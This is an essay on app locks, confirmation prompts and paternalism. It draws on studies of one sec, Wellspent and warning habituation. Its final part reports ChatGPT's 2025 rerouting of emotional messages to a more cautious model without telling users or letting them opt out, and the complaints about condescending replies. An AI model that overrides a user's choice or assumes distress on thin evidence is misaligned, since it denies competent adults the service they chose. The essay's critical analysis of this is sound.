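The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) compared three of these rules among 269 people aged 13 to 17. They installed a version of one sec, an app that interrupts attempts to open other apps. For two weeks it only recorded their use of social media, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. Then, for four weeks, each participant had one of three locks, which the researchers assigned at random:

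- The reflection group had to say why they wanted to open the app and how they felt, but only at every fifth opening. They chose from 13 reasons and 12 feelings.
- The planning group had to say at each opening how many minutes they wanted, up to 45. To get more time, they had to complete a small task, such as tracing a pattern, and set a new limit.
- The waiting group had to watch a breathing animation for six seconds at each opening and then confirm that they still wanted to go in.

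| Group | Time per day | Number of openings | Average length of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 31% less | 38% fewer | 27% longer |
| Waiting | 36% less | 59% fewer | 40% longer |

The reflection group's use hardly changed, but that group met no obstacle at four openings out of five, so the result doesn't show that giving a reason works less well than waiting. Every time people unlocked their phones, MindPhone, an earlier research app, asked either why they wanted to use the phone or what they wanted to do afterward. *How to stop overusing your phone*, the researchers' account on SciLogs, says that 28 people tried the app for two weeks. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second question significantly reduced use. Ines might therefore do better with a question about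 the evening she wants than with one about Instagram.

The six-second pause comes from the original one sec app. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks. Participants gave up 36 percent of their attempts to open an app after seeing the pause screen. By the end, they were opening 57 percent less often the apps they had chosen to restrict. The screen combines a message, a delay and a button for backing out. The button had the strongest effect, so being offered a chance to back out apparently helped people more than being made to wait.

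Reminders that appear during use can also reduce it. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 adult iPhone users to an app called Wellspent or to no app. Wellspent users chose their own time limits and, when they exceeded them, saw a full-screen reminder that they could always dismiss. Over three weeks, their time on the app they found most problematic fell by about 29 minutes a day compared with the control group. The estimate is uncertain because only 45 people supplied screen-time figures at each stage, and because the Wellspent group began with heavier use (77 minutes a day against 59), so it had more room to cut back.

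*Digital Addiction*, a 2022 experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, was much larger, with 1,933 participants. According to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), some participants could set a daily limit for each app on their phones. They could snooze a limit but usually couldn't override it immediately. Others were temporarily paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. The economists combined the results with a model of habit and self-control and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 percent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, according to The Hamilton Project.

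The evidence on harder tasks is more limited. Haliburton and colleagues report that tasks such as typing random digits reduced screen time. Lukoff and colleagues report that both parts of TypeOut added to its effect.

### Why less use does not show that a lock sorts requests

The Danish teenagers cut their use by 31 to 36 percent, and the American economists attributed 31 percent of use to poor self-control. The similarity doesn't establish that the locks removed only unwanted use, because the economists' figure is an average over different people in a different country and doesn't identify which minutes were unwanted.

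Suppose Ines tries to open Instagram 100 times in a month and would later regret 40 of those visits. Three very different locks could each stop 36 of her attempts:

| Lock | Regretted visits prevented | Wanted visits prevented | Fall in openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only visits she would regret | 36 | 0 | 36% |
| Stops visits at random | about 14 | about 22 | 36% |
| Stops only visits she wants | 0 | 36 | 36% |

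The third lock is more reasonable than it looks, because a pause is most annoying when someone is in a hurry, and people are often in a hurry because they have something particular to do. Someone who is bored has plenty of time to wait. One user told Haliburton and colleagues about putting the pause only on Instagram, because Snapchat has to open quickly to take a snapshot.

A trial therefore needs to measure three outcomes separately: how much people use the app, how often they regret unlocking it, and how often the lock keeps them from something they really wanted. The Danish trial measured the first closely but provides only indirect evidence on the other two. Participants' satisfaction with social media and their fear of missing out did not change, which suggests that the locks didn't often keep them from anything important. But their sense of control did not change either, and we would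 expect it to rise if the locks had mainly prevented visits they regretted. The waiting group did report slightly less overuse.

The authority emphasizes that use fell by about 40 percent during school hours, when social media is most likely to interfere with something else. But in the planning and waiting groups, it also fell by 36 to 39 percent in the afternoon and evening. If the locks had selectively prevented visits that conflicted with other goals, use should have fallen noticeably more during school hours. The similar reductions suggest that the locks instead made every visit a little more trouble. Some of the missing visits were also only postponed, since people stayed longer once they got in.

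A pause with a way out lets the person decide whether to go on, a safeguard that a strict block lacks. If Ines waits six seconds and then backs out, she probably didn't want much from Instagram. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint about the Danish trial, describes the locks as restoring decision points at the moment of access. The description fits because someone who taps an icon out of habit has hardly made a request, and the pause gives them a chance to make one.

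A user's decision to open the app anyway is harder to interpret. Haliburton and colleagues studied 1,039 people who already used one sec, with records covering 13.4 weeks on average and about 1.3 million attempts to open an app. Users backed out of 33 percent of these attempts. Over time they made fewer attempts, but they also backed out of a smaller share of them. One user explained that the mindless attempts had disappeared and the remaining ones usually had a purpose. Another had got used to waiting, so the pause was less of a deterrent. Both explanations predict this falling share, and the records don't include people's reasons.

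Use and regret can move in opposite directions. Lukoff and colleagues gave 46 Americans three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos, each for a week. The Explore version opened with recommendations, the Focus version with a search bar, and the Switch version let people change freely between the two.

| Version | Median minutes in the week | Control (1–7) | Satisfaction (1–7) | Fit with personal goals (1–7) |
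|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Focus | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

People spent more time in Focus than in Explore but said Focus fitted their goals better. Judging the two by screen time alone would have favored Explore. In a survey of 606 YouTube users for the same study, only 37 percent of the goals people mentioned were about spending less time, while 51 percent were about watching more or less of a particular kind of video.

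Participants used free switching sensibly. Many searched in Focus for what they had come for and turned on recommendations only afterward. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the Switch version because everyone used it last, after two weeks of practice, and the researchers had deliberately made Explore distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. The difference between Switch and Focus in fit with personal goals could also be due to chance. Still, the study gives good reason to think that an easy exit need not ruin a commitment, at least when the default screen hides the temptation.

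### Assistants that compare activity with an intention

A fixed limit on Instagram applies whatever Ines is doing there. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 computer users about this problem. One needed YouTube to study English and had to turn off a blocking program, then got distracted and wasted more time. The blocker failed first by stopping something the person wanted to do, and then by leaving them with no protection once it was off.

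Choi and colleagues built an assistant that works as follows:

1. The user types an intention, such as "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to make it more specific. The user can skip them.
2. Every two seconds, a language model compares the screen with the intention and gives a distraction score from 0 (perfectly aligned) to 1 (completely unrelated).
3. If the score rises to 0.5 or more and stays there for four seconds, a polite message invites the user to return to the task. The message repeats every 30 seconds until the user does.
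4. The user can mark a message as wrong, and the model takes the correction into account.

The assistant never blocks anything. Twenty-two students and job seekers spent one week each with the assistant, a program that repeated their intention every 25 minutes, and a program that only recorded their activity, in random order. They were off task 10.4 percent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 percent with the reminder program. They also rated their sessions with the assistant as closer to what they had intended, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23.

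The first result is weaker than it seems because the same kind of distraction score both triggered the messages and measured the time off task. Participants may partly have learned to avoid whatever set off the messages. Their own ratings are better evidence, but they showed only a small drop in regret. Participants also found the assistant more disruptive than either of the other programs.

Users marked 50 of the 161 messages they rated, or 31 percent, as wrong. The overall error rate may differ, since they rated messages in only 90 sessions. The model did better in the researchers' test on prepared recordings, where about 96 percent of the moments it classified as distraction really were, although it missed about a quarter of all distractions. The researchers made the recordings by splicing together two unrelated tasks, such as studying and planning a trip. Real distractions are often less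 clear-cut. The assistant told one participant not to get distracted during a chat with other people, and it can't have been obvious from the screen whether the chat mattered.

The assistant comes closer than a time limit to distinguishing a lapse from a change of mind. If Ines writes that she will study contract law and drifts to Instagram, the mismatch suggests a lapse. If she decides to take the evening off, she can end the session and enter "resting while watching YouTube" as her new intention, and the assistant will treat her work documents as the distraction. She has to put her change of mind into words, but nobody judges it. She could also enter a new intention only to silence the messages, and the model could not detect this because it compares what she is doing only with the intention she entered.

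To do even this much, the assistant has to look at everything on Ines's screen. About half of the participants raised privacy concerns, and one turned the program off when dealing with payments. A friend who asked her "Are you still studying?" would need to know much less.

### Who takes part

Most people who install one sec already think they use their phones too much and want help. We may learn a good deal from their results about Ines, who also asked for a lock, but little about what would happen if phone makers turned one on for everyone. The Danish trial has the opposite limitation, because the authority recruited teenagers and gave them an incentive to take part, so many of them may never have made a commitment that the lock could help them keep. Their results show how friction affects use in general, but not how often it held someone to a goal of her own.

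Haliburton and colleagues recruited through a banner inside the one sec app, so they missed everyone who had already deleted it. This also affects their graphs of behavior over time, because many participants had installed the app only recently and the later months include only the smaller group who had kept using it. That group may have differed from the rest from the start. If people who kept giving in to Instagram tended to delete one sec in the first month, average Instagram use would appear to fall even if nobody changed.

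Some of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Frederik Riedel, who developed one sec, and David Grüning, an academic researcher, co-wrote both one sec studies and worked with the Danish authority on its trial. They have also done other work together, according to one sec. One author of the Wellspent trial works for the company that makes Wellspent. These ties don't make the usage figures wrong, since the phones recorded most of them automatically, but a company is more likely to count app openings than to ask former users why they left.

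*Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?*, a registered four-week trial with new one sec users, should help. It will compare locks that act before and after people enter an app with a control group, and it will measure how many people drop out and whether the others reach the amount of use they consider ideal. An even better trial would also cover individual visits. The next morning, researchers could show participants a few of their visits from the day before and ask which they regretted, then show them a few visits they had abandoned at the lock and ask which they had needed. The researchers would also turn the lock off for a random selection of openings to see what participants do without it.

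### Strict locks and loosened settings

According to Lukoff and colleagues, earlier studies generally found that stricter tools reduce screen time more, but strictness also frustrates people and leads them to abandon the tool. Suppose a strict lock halves people's use but 70 percent of them delete it within a month, while a gentle one reduces use by 30 percent and 20 percent delete it. At the end of the month, the strict lock is reducing the group's use by 15 percent and the gentle one by 24 percent. Haliburton and colleagues report that light restrictions also struck the best balance between effectiveness and user experience in GoalKeeper's trial.

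A lock can also be too weak. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested changes to iPhone settings that people could easily reverse, and their old pattern of use began to return after a few days. Wellspent seems to have been about strict enough for a short trial. In the third week, when use was voluntary, 25 people (78 percent) continued, and they stopped within a minute of about a third of the reminders, as they had the week before. But the trial found no clear reduction in problematic social media use, its main outcome, and three weeks is too short to show who would still have the app months later.

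People who keep using a tool often weaken it. HabitLab, a research tool for spending less time online, offered obstacles of varying difficulty, and researchers examined the records of more than 8,000 users. As Lukoff and colleagues summarize the findings, people tended to start with difficult obstacles and gradually move to easier ones, but kept hoping to return to the difficult ones. Haliburton and colleagues add that the findings give reason to doubt that they would return.

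Those users had not changed their minds about the goal, at least by their own account. They may have been lapsing, though unlike an ordinary lapse, one tap in the settings allows many later visits. But some had probably learned that the obstacle they chose on the first day was harder than they needed. A person who can't know in advance how annoying a lock will be needs to be able to adjust it, so it would be wrong to treat every adjustment as a failure of will.

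The circumstances in which people adjust these apps give some indication of whether they are choosing deliberately. One Wellspent user postponed the reminders whenever he or she wanted to stay on social media longer, which defeats the purpose of setting them in advance. Among the one sec users, 27 percent took at least one break from the app of two days or more. Breaks began most often on Fridays, and attempts to open the restricted apps rose sharply in the hours just before. Haliburton and colleagues infer that people decided impulsively. But some breaks were deliberate. One user turned the app off for holidays and back on after noticing hours spent on short videos. When people came back from a break, their attempts to open the restricted apps dropped again within hours, so the break had little lasting effect on those who returned.

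A strict lock does little if there is an easier way out of the commitment. If Ines has to type thirty digits to open Instagram but can raise her limit with one tap, she will soon learn to raise the limit, and a stricter lock would only encourage this. The rule for British deposit limits would suit her better, since she would have to wait a day and then confirm before loosening her limit. When she came to confirm, the app could ask whether she wants a different goal or just had a bad evening.

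The lock on a single visit could then be quite weak. A short pause and a button for backing out would catch many of her habitual taps, and she would wait six seconds to read her sister's message. The app should also let her in once without changing the limit, so that she never has to turn off the whole arrangement to read one message. Some lapses would still get through every week. A lock with no override would prevent more of them, and Ines may knowingly choose one for the month before her exams, as Carla chose a fixed term at GAMSTOP. But a strict lock should be opt-in, because it also stops visits she has good reason to make and leaves no record of how many there were.

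## Confirmation prompts that people stop reading

Instead of making Ines wait a day before she raises her limit, her app could show her a box with the question "Are you sure?" and the buttons "Yes" and "Cancel". This voluntariness check takes less effort than any other, and software already uses it when people delete photos, close documents or install programs. Ines has pressed "Yes" on hundreds of similar boxes, and she may press it on this one without reading it.

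### How people get used to prompts

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something after encountering it repeatedly. According to the usual theory, the brain forms a model of a new sight or sound, compares later ones with it, and responds less when they match. People don't notice this, so they can keep believing that warnings matter while paying less and less attention to them.

People can start paying less attention to a warning almost at once. In one brain-imaging experiment, activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes while they looked at 40 computer warnings, four times each day. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 places in an image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered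 overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

The same researchers then had 102 students use a specially built app store on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps, with instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as recording audio at any time or charging purchases to their credit card. At first they rejected 87 percent of these apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55 percent. They still cared about the permissions, since participants rated their concern about them at 6 out of 7 on average. But the apps were safe, so ignoring a warning did no harm, and that may have made the warnings easier to ignore.

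People can also fail to read a prompt the first time it appears, if it looks like others they have seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 600 paid participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. A routine notice about their score followed each picture, and after about four notices their responses to it stopped getting much faster. An unexpected message also appeared once, either after the first picture or after 14 notices. When the message was a request for their location that looked much like the notices, about 25 percent of people accepted it at the start and about 46 percent after the 14 notices. There was no such increase for two messages that looked different. Other participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a message and responded to it about as quickly late in the task as early on, so tiredness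 doesn't explain the result.

The participants saw all these notices within a few minutes, and some may have learned where to click. But a later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports the same carry-over in three more experiments, two of them in the field. Ines may therefore ignore her new app's box the first time it appears.

### Licenses, browser warnings and alerts

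In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software license agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Sauro's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* quotes the study as finding that more than half of the users took less than eight seconds. Sauro's own records of about 2,500 people installing software show a median of six seconds on the license page. However, people have to accept a license to get the program, so skipping the text can be sensible. Ines has a real alternative, because she can press "Cancel" and keep her limit.

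People heed some warnings. In 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings about dangerous websites and insecure connections. Firefox users continued past 7 percent of the malware warnings, and Chrome users continued past 23 percent. For insecure connections, the figures were 33 percent in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome.

Design probably explains part of the difference. Firefox's connection warning included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". Firefox also let people save an exception for a site, so they didn't keep seeing the same warning. But Chrome blocked some important sites outright when their connections were insecure, so its figures left out warnings that people would have been especially likely to heed. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Comparing warnings within Chrome avoids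 this problem. People went past the most common type of connection warning 82 percent of the time, but went past warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, only 57 percent of the time. They also went past the common type faster.

Doctors override many of the dose and drug-interaction alerts in prescribing software, and users of AI agents that ask permission before every action could get used to approving without reading. But a high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. A doctor may override an alert because she already knows about the interaction and has adjusted the dose.

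### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose Ines's app receives 200 requests to raise a limit, half from people having a lapse and half from people who have changed their minds. When the app asks "Are you sure?", 97 percent of those having a lapse and 99 percent of those who have changed their minds press "Yes".

| | Yes | Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 97 | 3 |
| Change of mind | 99 | 1 |

Before the app asked, the chance that a given request was a change of mind was 50 percent. Of the 196 people who pressed "Yes", 99 had changed their minds, which is 50.5 percent. More generally, the answer multiplies the odds of a change of mind by

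0.99 / 0.97 ≈ 1.02

whatever those odds were before. If only one request in five had been a change of mind, a "yes" would have raised the chance from 20 percent to 20.3 percent. The same calculation applies to voluntariness. If drunk people press "Yes" almost as often as sober ones, the answer gives the app almost no evidence of whether Ines is sober.

Pressing "Cancel" is stronger evidence of a lapse, since three of the four people who pressed it were lapsing. But all four withdrew their requests by pressing it, so there is no longer anything to decide about them.

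The important number is the gap between the two groups, not the overall share of people who press "Yes". If only 2 percent of requests were lapses, a box could stop every lapse and 98 percent of people would still confirm. If half were lapses, the same confirmation rate would mean the box stopped at most 4 percent of them. In general, if a share *s* of requests are lapses and a share *c* of people confirm, the box stops at most a share (1 − *c*) / *s* of the lapses. A holder therefore needs some idea of how common lapses are before drawing conclusions from a confirmation rate.

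Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, measured a gap of this kind for a different decision. They sent people to a games website that appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in. The installation box named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary box, 63 percent installed the plug-in when the publisher was genuine and 61 percent when it was suspicious. The ratio of these rates is 1.04, so a person's decision to install was almost no evidence that the publisher was genuine.

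### Which remedies restore attention

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested boxes that drew attention to the publisher's name. In a separate experiment, they had people dismiss similar boxes for up to two and a half minutes, then changed the message to an instruction to press "No" instead. The last column below gives the share of people who pressed "No" the first time the new message appeared.

| Change to the box | Installed from suspicious publisher | Installed from genuine publisher | Ratio | Followed the new message |
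|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 63% | 1.04 | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 39% | 65% | 1.64 | 15% |
| Highlighting and a 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 1.91 | 59% |
| Moving the cursor across the text | 36% | 56% | 1.54 | 58% |
| Retyping the text | 32% | 60% | 1.84 | 73% |

Bright colors helped people seeing the box for the first time, but after many repetitions a brightly colored box worked no better than an ordinary one. Boxes that made people wait or do something remained much more effective. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up study, compared different amounts of repetition. With an ordinary box, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to a changed message to a third. Only the two designs that made people interact with the text showed no such decline.

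**Forced delay.** A short delay can help, but a longer one may only discourage approval of any request, harmless or not. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game asked for access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. When the delay increased from five seconds to ten, approval fell from 27 to 19 percent for the files and from 36 to 24 percent for the cookie. The longer delay discouraged both approvals about equally, but each group had fewer than 40 people, so these figures are rough. A delay in a confirmation box also serves a different purpose from the day's wait for a higher deposit limit, which gives an urge time to pass.

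**Required action.** In the same experiment, retyping reduced approval of the excessive request to 7 percent, but it also reduced approval of the harmless one, from 57 percent with an ordinary box to 23 percent. Moving the cursor across the text was quicker, adding only three or four seconds once people had learned how. However, *Interactive friction in consent forms* (Geels, 2021), a bachelor's thesis with 216 participants, found that making people interact with a form before consenting did not improve their attention or deliberation. Interaction may work better when it directs people to one important detail than when they have a whole policy to consider.

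In the app-store experiment, students whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76 percent of the risky apps after three weeks, compared with 55 percent for those with a fixed design. The students with changing warnings had also started at 87 percent, so varying the design slows habituation but doesn't prevent it. It takes users almost no extra time.

**Rarity and timing.** The odds that a student would reject a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings, though this estimate is uncertain. A rare prompt won't help much if it looks like all the other boxes people see, so it should also look different, and it shouldn't interrupt what the person is doing. According to the Brigham Young University announcement *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), up to 90 percent of users disregarded warnings that appeared during activities such as typing or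 watching a video.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of this research with 1,236 people, adding a small bonus for each correct click. Participants lost everything they had accumulated if they clicked through when they shouldn't have. They made fewer mistakes when they had money to lose, and a first loss briefly made them more careful. Ines gets no such feedback from her app, so if she presses "Yes" too readily, she may not notice the harm until her exam.

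### A question that lapses and changes of mind answer differently

All these experiments gave people something to notice, such as a misspelled name, a forbidden permission or a new instruction. "Are you sure?" gives Ines nothing new to notice, because she already knows she is raising her limit. Making her type "I want to raise my limit" would ensure that she read the sentence, but she could type it just as sincerely during a lapse. Remedies for habituation can therefore get her to read the question without making her answer more informative.

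The app should instead ask something that people answer differently depending on why they want more time, such as "Do you still want to spend less time on Instagram?" Suppose 60 percent of people in a lapse say yes, compared with 10 percent of those who have changed their minds. Of the 200 people in the earlier example, 130 would say no. Ninety of them, or 69 percent, would have changed their minds, compared with 50.5 percent of those who said they were sure. The 70 who said yes would mostly be lapsing, and the app could suggest that they keep the limit until tomorrow.

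These percentages are invented, and none of the experiments above tested such a question. Many people in a lapse might give whatever answer opened the app fastest. The app could reduce this problem by granting the increase whatever they answered, so they would gain nothing by lying. An open question, such as the Canadian gamblers' "What has changed?", takes more effort and is harder to answer by reflex. But if the app asked it every evening, Ines would soon have a stock reply. The app should ask it only when she wants to change the limit, not each time she opens Instagram.

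### A moment's pause, and who takes the blame

An ordinary confirmation box makes people pause even if they don't read it. The pause catches slips, as when Ines touches the wrong button, but an "undo" button would correct most slips without interrupting everyone else. When a request is deliberate, the pause is usually too short for much thought. Nearly half of the Chrome users who went past a connection warning did so within 1.5 seconds. The app one sec gets better results with a longer pause and an option to back out.

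Stopping three lapses in 100 would still be worthwhile if the box had no drawbacks. The box takes Ines only a second, but it also gives her more practice at confirming without reading, and that habit can carry over to a warning about her bank account. A designer who considers only that second of her time will add too many boxes.

The box can also shift blame to the user. Suppose a gambling site asks Carla "Are you sure?" before raising her deposit limit, and she loses the rent again. The site has a record that she confirmed. On the view that adults may make their own mistakes, it may have been entitled to follow her instruction. But if the site knows that nearly everyone presses "Yes", it can't honestly present her answer as evidence that she had thought about it. *Stop the Consent Theater* (Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz, 2021) makes a similar criticism of cookie notices, arguing that they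 train people to accept everything and that people who don't understand what they are accepting haven't given informed consent. Vance also thinks users deserve only part of the blame. "Our brains are working against us," he says in Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*.

The holder has more control over the answers than the user may realize. In a field experiment with cookie banners, Lin (*Designing Consent*, 2026) found that people's choices changed considerably when some options required extra clicks. Böhme and Köpsell found that people consented less often when the buttons presented the decision as voluntary. A holder that chooses the wording and layout shares responsibility for the answers, especially if it profits from one of them.

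The app can also test its confirmation box by showing it to a random half of the people who ask for a higher limit. If as many people regret the change the next morning in both groups, the box isn't filtering out lapses, and the app should remove it or ask a better question.

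## ChatGPT's switching of emotional conversations and the objection from disrespect

Hardly anyone takes an "Are you sure?" box personally, because an app shows the same box to everyone. People may feel differently about a check that responds to something they have just said. In September 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found that it was passing some of their messages to a different model from the one they had chosen, and many complained that the company was treating them like children. Their complaint suggests an objection to voluntariness checks, which is that checking a competent adult's state of mind might insult her even if it causes no delay and takes no effort.

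Suppose Ruth pays for ChatGPT and has chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose warm style she likes. She is using it to write a eulogy for her brother. She types that she can't face tomorrow, meaning the funeral. The next reply comes from a different, more cautious model and gives her the number of a crisis line.

### What OpenAI told its users

OpenAI had announced the change on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before answering. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* connects the plan to incidents in which ChatGPT had validated people's delusions, and to a wrongful-death lawsuit.

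On 28 September, after users had noticed the switching, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, explained it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that "sensitive and emotional topics" now triggered the switch, that it was temporary and decided separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics went well beyond acute distress, and that the switch was obvious only to people who asked about it.

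Subscribers could not turn the switching off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one user who wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow." Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a user complained that even speaking about bad days could set off the safeguards. These views come from people angry enough to post, so they don't show how many users objected.

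Ruth objects that the system misjudged her, overrode a choice she had paid for, and didn't tell her. It also never asked her anything, so the switching was not a voluntariness check. People who resented the switching might not have minded being asked.

A system that looks for something rare will often make mistakes like this one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company accepts some false alarms to catch enough of these conversations. Suppose, as a guess, that its system flags 90 percent of these users and 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 of the 150 who had such conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 12 percent of the people it flagged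 would be at risk. The true share could be even lower if the system responds to emotional topics in general.

The error-cost rule from the firearm lists can still favor acting on a 12 percent chance, because the harm is death and a cautious reply burdens Ruth very little. Someone who objects to disrespect thinks this calculation leaves something out.

### What OpenAI has changed

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant five days after Turley's statement to recognize distress better. It then began sending sensitive messages to that model instead of the slower reasoning model. Ruth would have got her reply sooner, but still not from GPT-4o.

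There was a good reason not to leave such messages with GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared replies to especially difficult conversations judged that the new GPT-5 model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, but a difference that large suggests that switching helped people who really were in danger. We can infer little from it about people like Ruth, because the researchers chose conversations in which a model was likely to respond badly.

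In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, which only 0.1 percent of users still chose on any given day. It also promised to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses" and endorsed "treating adults like adults". Retiring the model ended the dispute by removing the option that users had wanted to keep.

The same month, the company began using people's behavior and account details to estimate whether they were under 18, so that it could restrict what minors see. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can at least correct the error with a selfie, but this puts the burden of proof on her. Feinberg wanted to avoid putting that burden on someone whom bystanders stop at a bridge.

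Later changes concerned tone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) admits that the previous model sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and says the new one will use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, people who only wanted information felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking, and some canceled their subscriptions. In OpenAI's example, someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model begins by assuring them that they aren't broken. The new one omits this and discusses the city, but still says near the end that their difficulty is not a personal failure.

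Paying users can now stop ChatGPT from automatically moving hard questions to a model that reasons for longer. OpenAI does not seem to let them do this for messages that suggest distress. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that conversations about mental health require "respect for people's agency", but it is hard to say what that means when the person's state of mind is in doubt.

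### Where the insult might lie

Several philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of the attitude it involves toward a person rather than because it limits her liberty. Their accounts can explain why someone might resent a question she is free to ignore, but not all of them imply that asking it is wrong.

In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin holds that one person acts paternalistically toward another when she substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other's, on a matter that is legitimately the other's to control, because she considers her own superior. She need not be acting for the other person's good. Switching Ruth's model fits this description well, but asking her a question doesn't, as long as she still decides what happens next. A question would fit if the person had firmly asked not to discuss her state of mind, since that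 too is normally hers to control.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines paternalism as trying to benefit someone because of a negative judgment of her ability to make the right decision for herself, even when she has the relevant information. Quong thinks this wrongs her by treating her as if she lacked the ability to plan and pursue her own life. Since the definition doesn't require interference, even a question can be paternalistic. The friend holding the smoker's cigarettes would be acting paternalistically if he asked because he thought she couldn't be trusted to decide after a bad day, but not if he asked because he didn't know whether she still wanted to quit. In the second case, he would have made no negative judgment of her ability.

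This distinction is less clear when the holder only suspects that someone is impaired. A friend who thinks there is a 12 percent chance that Ruth is suicidal hasn't concluded that she can't manage her own affairs, and may think she probably can. On Quong's account, she has little to object to if he asks in order to find out, but more if he has already made up his mind and asks only to be polite.

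In *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), Nicolas Cornell focuses on what paternalistic actions express. They imply that the actor knows better than the other person about something that is hers to decide, which can be insulting whatever the actor privately believes. The wording of a question therefore matters a great deal. "Do you still want to quit?" implies that the smoker knows something her friend doesn't, while "Are you sure you're in a fit state to decide?" implies that he may be the better judge. The phrase "Stop. Take a breath." took nothing away from anyone but told people that they were panicking, so Cornell's account also fits the complaints about it.

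In *What's Wrong with Paternalism* (2016), David Enoch raises a difficulty for any account that focuses on beliefs: how can a belief about someone's likely mistakes wrong her if the evidence supports it? A sister who has watched Owen relapse four times doesn't wrong him by expecting a fifth, and she could hardly stop expecting it if she tried. If she wrongs him, it must be in how she acts on the belief. This makes a brief question easier to defend than a refusal to return his card, because by asking she lets his answer count against her expectation instead of acting on the expectation alone.

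All four accounts therefore give grounds for condemning the override of a competent adult's clear answer. Only Quong's and Cornell's give her much reason to object to being asked when the holder will accept her answer, and even then her objection depends on why or how he asks.

### Critics who see no separate wrong

Some philosophers see nothing to object to here beyond the ordinary drawbacks of interference. Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends even coercive paternalism on the ground that people in general reason badly in predictable ways. A law that protects everyone from a common mistake doesn't rank anyone below anyone else, and in her view acknowledging a real weakness isn't disrespectful. Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) also denies that paternalism is inherently disrespectful.

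Ordinary advice gives these critics some support. If a friend tells Ruth, unasked, that her eulogy is too long, he plainly thinks he knows better than she does about something that is hers to decide. She may be irritated, but few people would say he has wronged her. So thinking or implying that one knows better than someone can't be enough to seriously wrong them.

But Conly's argument applies better to a seat-belt law than to ChatGPT's switching. The law implies nothing about any particular driver, whereas the switch responds to something the system inferred about Ruth that night. To defend a single question, the critics need only show that the insult is small, as it usually is between friends. A company with more than a billion weekly users should take the insult more seriously, because some of them will experience it every time they mention a bad day.

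### The presumption of capacity

English law protects people from this kind of doubt but still lets others ask questions. Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone dealing with an adult under the Act to assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help her decide.

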